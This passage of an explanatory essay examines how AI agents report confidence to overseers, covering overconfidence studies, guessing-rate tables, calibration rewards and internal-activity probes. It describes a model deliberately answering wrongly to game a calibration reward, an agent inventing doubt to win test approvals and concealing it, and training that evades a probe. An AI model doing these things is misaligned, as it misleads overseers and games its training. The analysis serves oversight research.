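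Telling the reviewing model to look for bugs, instead of asking whether the work was correct, reduced overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points. For GPT-5.2-Codex, this lowered the estimates for good and bad work equally. For the other two models, it lowered them more for bad work, though the difference could be due to chance.

An overconfident agent may never ask the overseer to approve a test. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models nine programming contracts in sequence, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure. They chose the contracts so that the model could complete half of them. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimates of their chances of success, but those estimates were too high, so they accepted too many contracts. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures and was accepting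 about half by the fifth contract, while GPT-4.1 barely changed.

An agent in the repair example might make the same mistake. If it is 92% sure of its guesses but right only half the time, it will never ask for the test and will lose 40 per fault on average. Changing how the overseer handles requests would not fix this, so researchers who find that an agent tests too little should check its confidence before blaming the approval process.

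The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures whether models admit ignorance about facts. Its "hallucination rate" is how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer. The table gives rates from two of the firm's articles, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

| Model | Published in | Rate of guessing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 59% |
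| GPT-6.2 Sol | November 2026 | 55% |
| GPT-6 Astra | October 2026 | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | October 2026 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October 2026 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 4% |

More capable models don't seem to have more of this kind of self-knowledge. Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 have similar overall scores but very different guessing rates, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has a higher guessing rate than GPT-6 Astra despite its better overall score. The benchmark covers factual recall and doesn't ask for probabilities, so a low guessing rate doesn't guarantee that an agent will know when to run a test.

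Training can improve calibration. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) points out that a reward based only on right and wrong answers doesn't penalise guessing. Its method subtracts a Brier penalty on the model's stated confidence from this reward, and produces models that are accurate and better calibrated. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on this method's reward and also uses the confidence a model expresses while it reasons.

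If such a reward weights the calibration penalty too heavily, a model can score better by answering wrongly on purpose. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of getting a question right, and its reward is 1 point for a correct answer minus twice the Brier penalty. If it tries its best and reports 30% confidence, its expected reward is 0.3 − 2 × 0.21 = −0.12. If it deliberately gives a wrong answer and reports 0%, it gets 0. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that badly designed rewards do lead to reward hacking, and that accuracy suffers most on harder questions. Some of the safer designs still made models relatively overconfident or underconfident.

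### Agents that invent doubt

Models in these studies mostly expressed too little uncertainty. Kaddour and colleagues found that when models estimated their chance of success, 62% of estimates for failed tasks were at least 70%, while only 11% of estimates for successful tasks were below 30%. But these models had nothing to gain by sounding unsure, unlike an agent trained on approval rewards.

Checking calibration won't always expose an agent that understates its confidence. Suppose an agent is 95% sure of X on half of its faults and 95% sure of Y on the other half, but always reports even odds. Half of the faults are X, so its reports look perfectly calibrated. Its average Brier score is still worse, at 0.25 instead of the 0.0475 it could get by reporting its real confidence. An overseer can't see that lower figure, but could estimate it by giving the same logs to another model that has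 no stake in the approval.

The overseer can also check the agent's reported uncertainty against the repair it names. If the agent reports even odds but its named repair would be right 95% of the time, it is overstating its uncertainty. It could hide this by naming repairs at random, but it would then have to carry them out after most refusals, and would fix only half of the faults instead of 95%. This deters an agent that cares about fixing faults, but not one that cares only about approval. A fixed budget, like those in the delegation models described earlier, would limit how much testing either agent could get approved by exaggerating its uncertainty.

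Overseers might be able to gauge an agent's uncertainty from the model's internal activity, without relying on what the agent reports. This activity consists of large sets of numbers, and researchers can train a small program, called a probe, to predict from them whether the model's answer will be right. Barkan and colleagues cite earlier work that inferred confidence from such activity. Kaddour and colleagues cite research by Lindsey (2026) suggesting that models have some limited awareness of their own internal states, in which case their reports may be more than guesses. If a probe suggested that the agent was 95% sure of X but the agent reported even odds, the overseer could ask for more evidence.

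A probe has to learn from questions with known answers, so it may be unreliable on new kinds of faults. It also can't reveal doubts that an overconfident agent should have but doesn't. If designers reward an agent for passing the probe's check, training may change the agent's internal activity so that the probe no longer detects invented doubt.

Even a fairly accurate probe would raise many false alarms if invented doubt were rare. Suppose 5% of requests contain invented doubt, and the probe flags 90% of those and 10% of the honest ones. An overseer who refused every flagged request would then block about two honest requests for every dishonest one.
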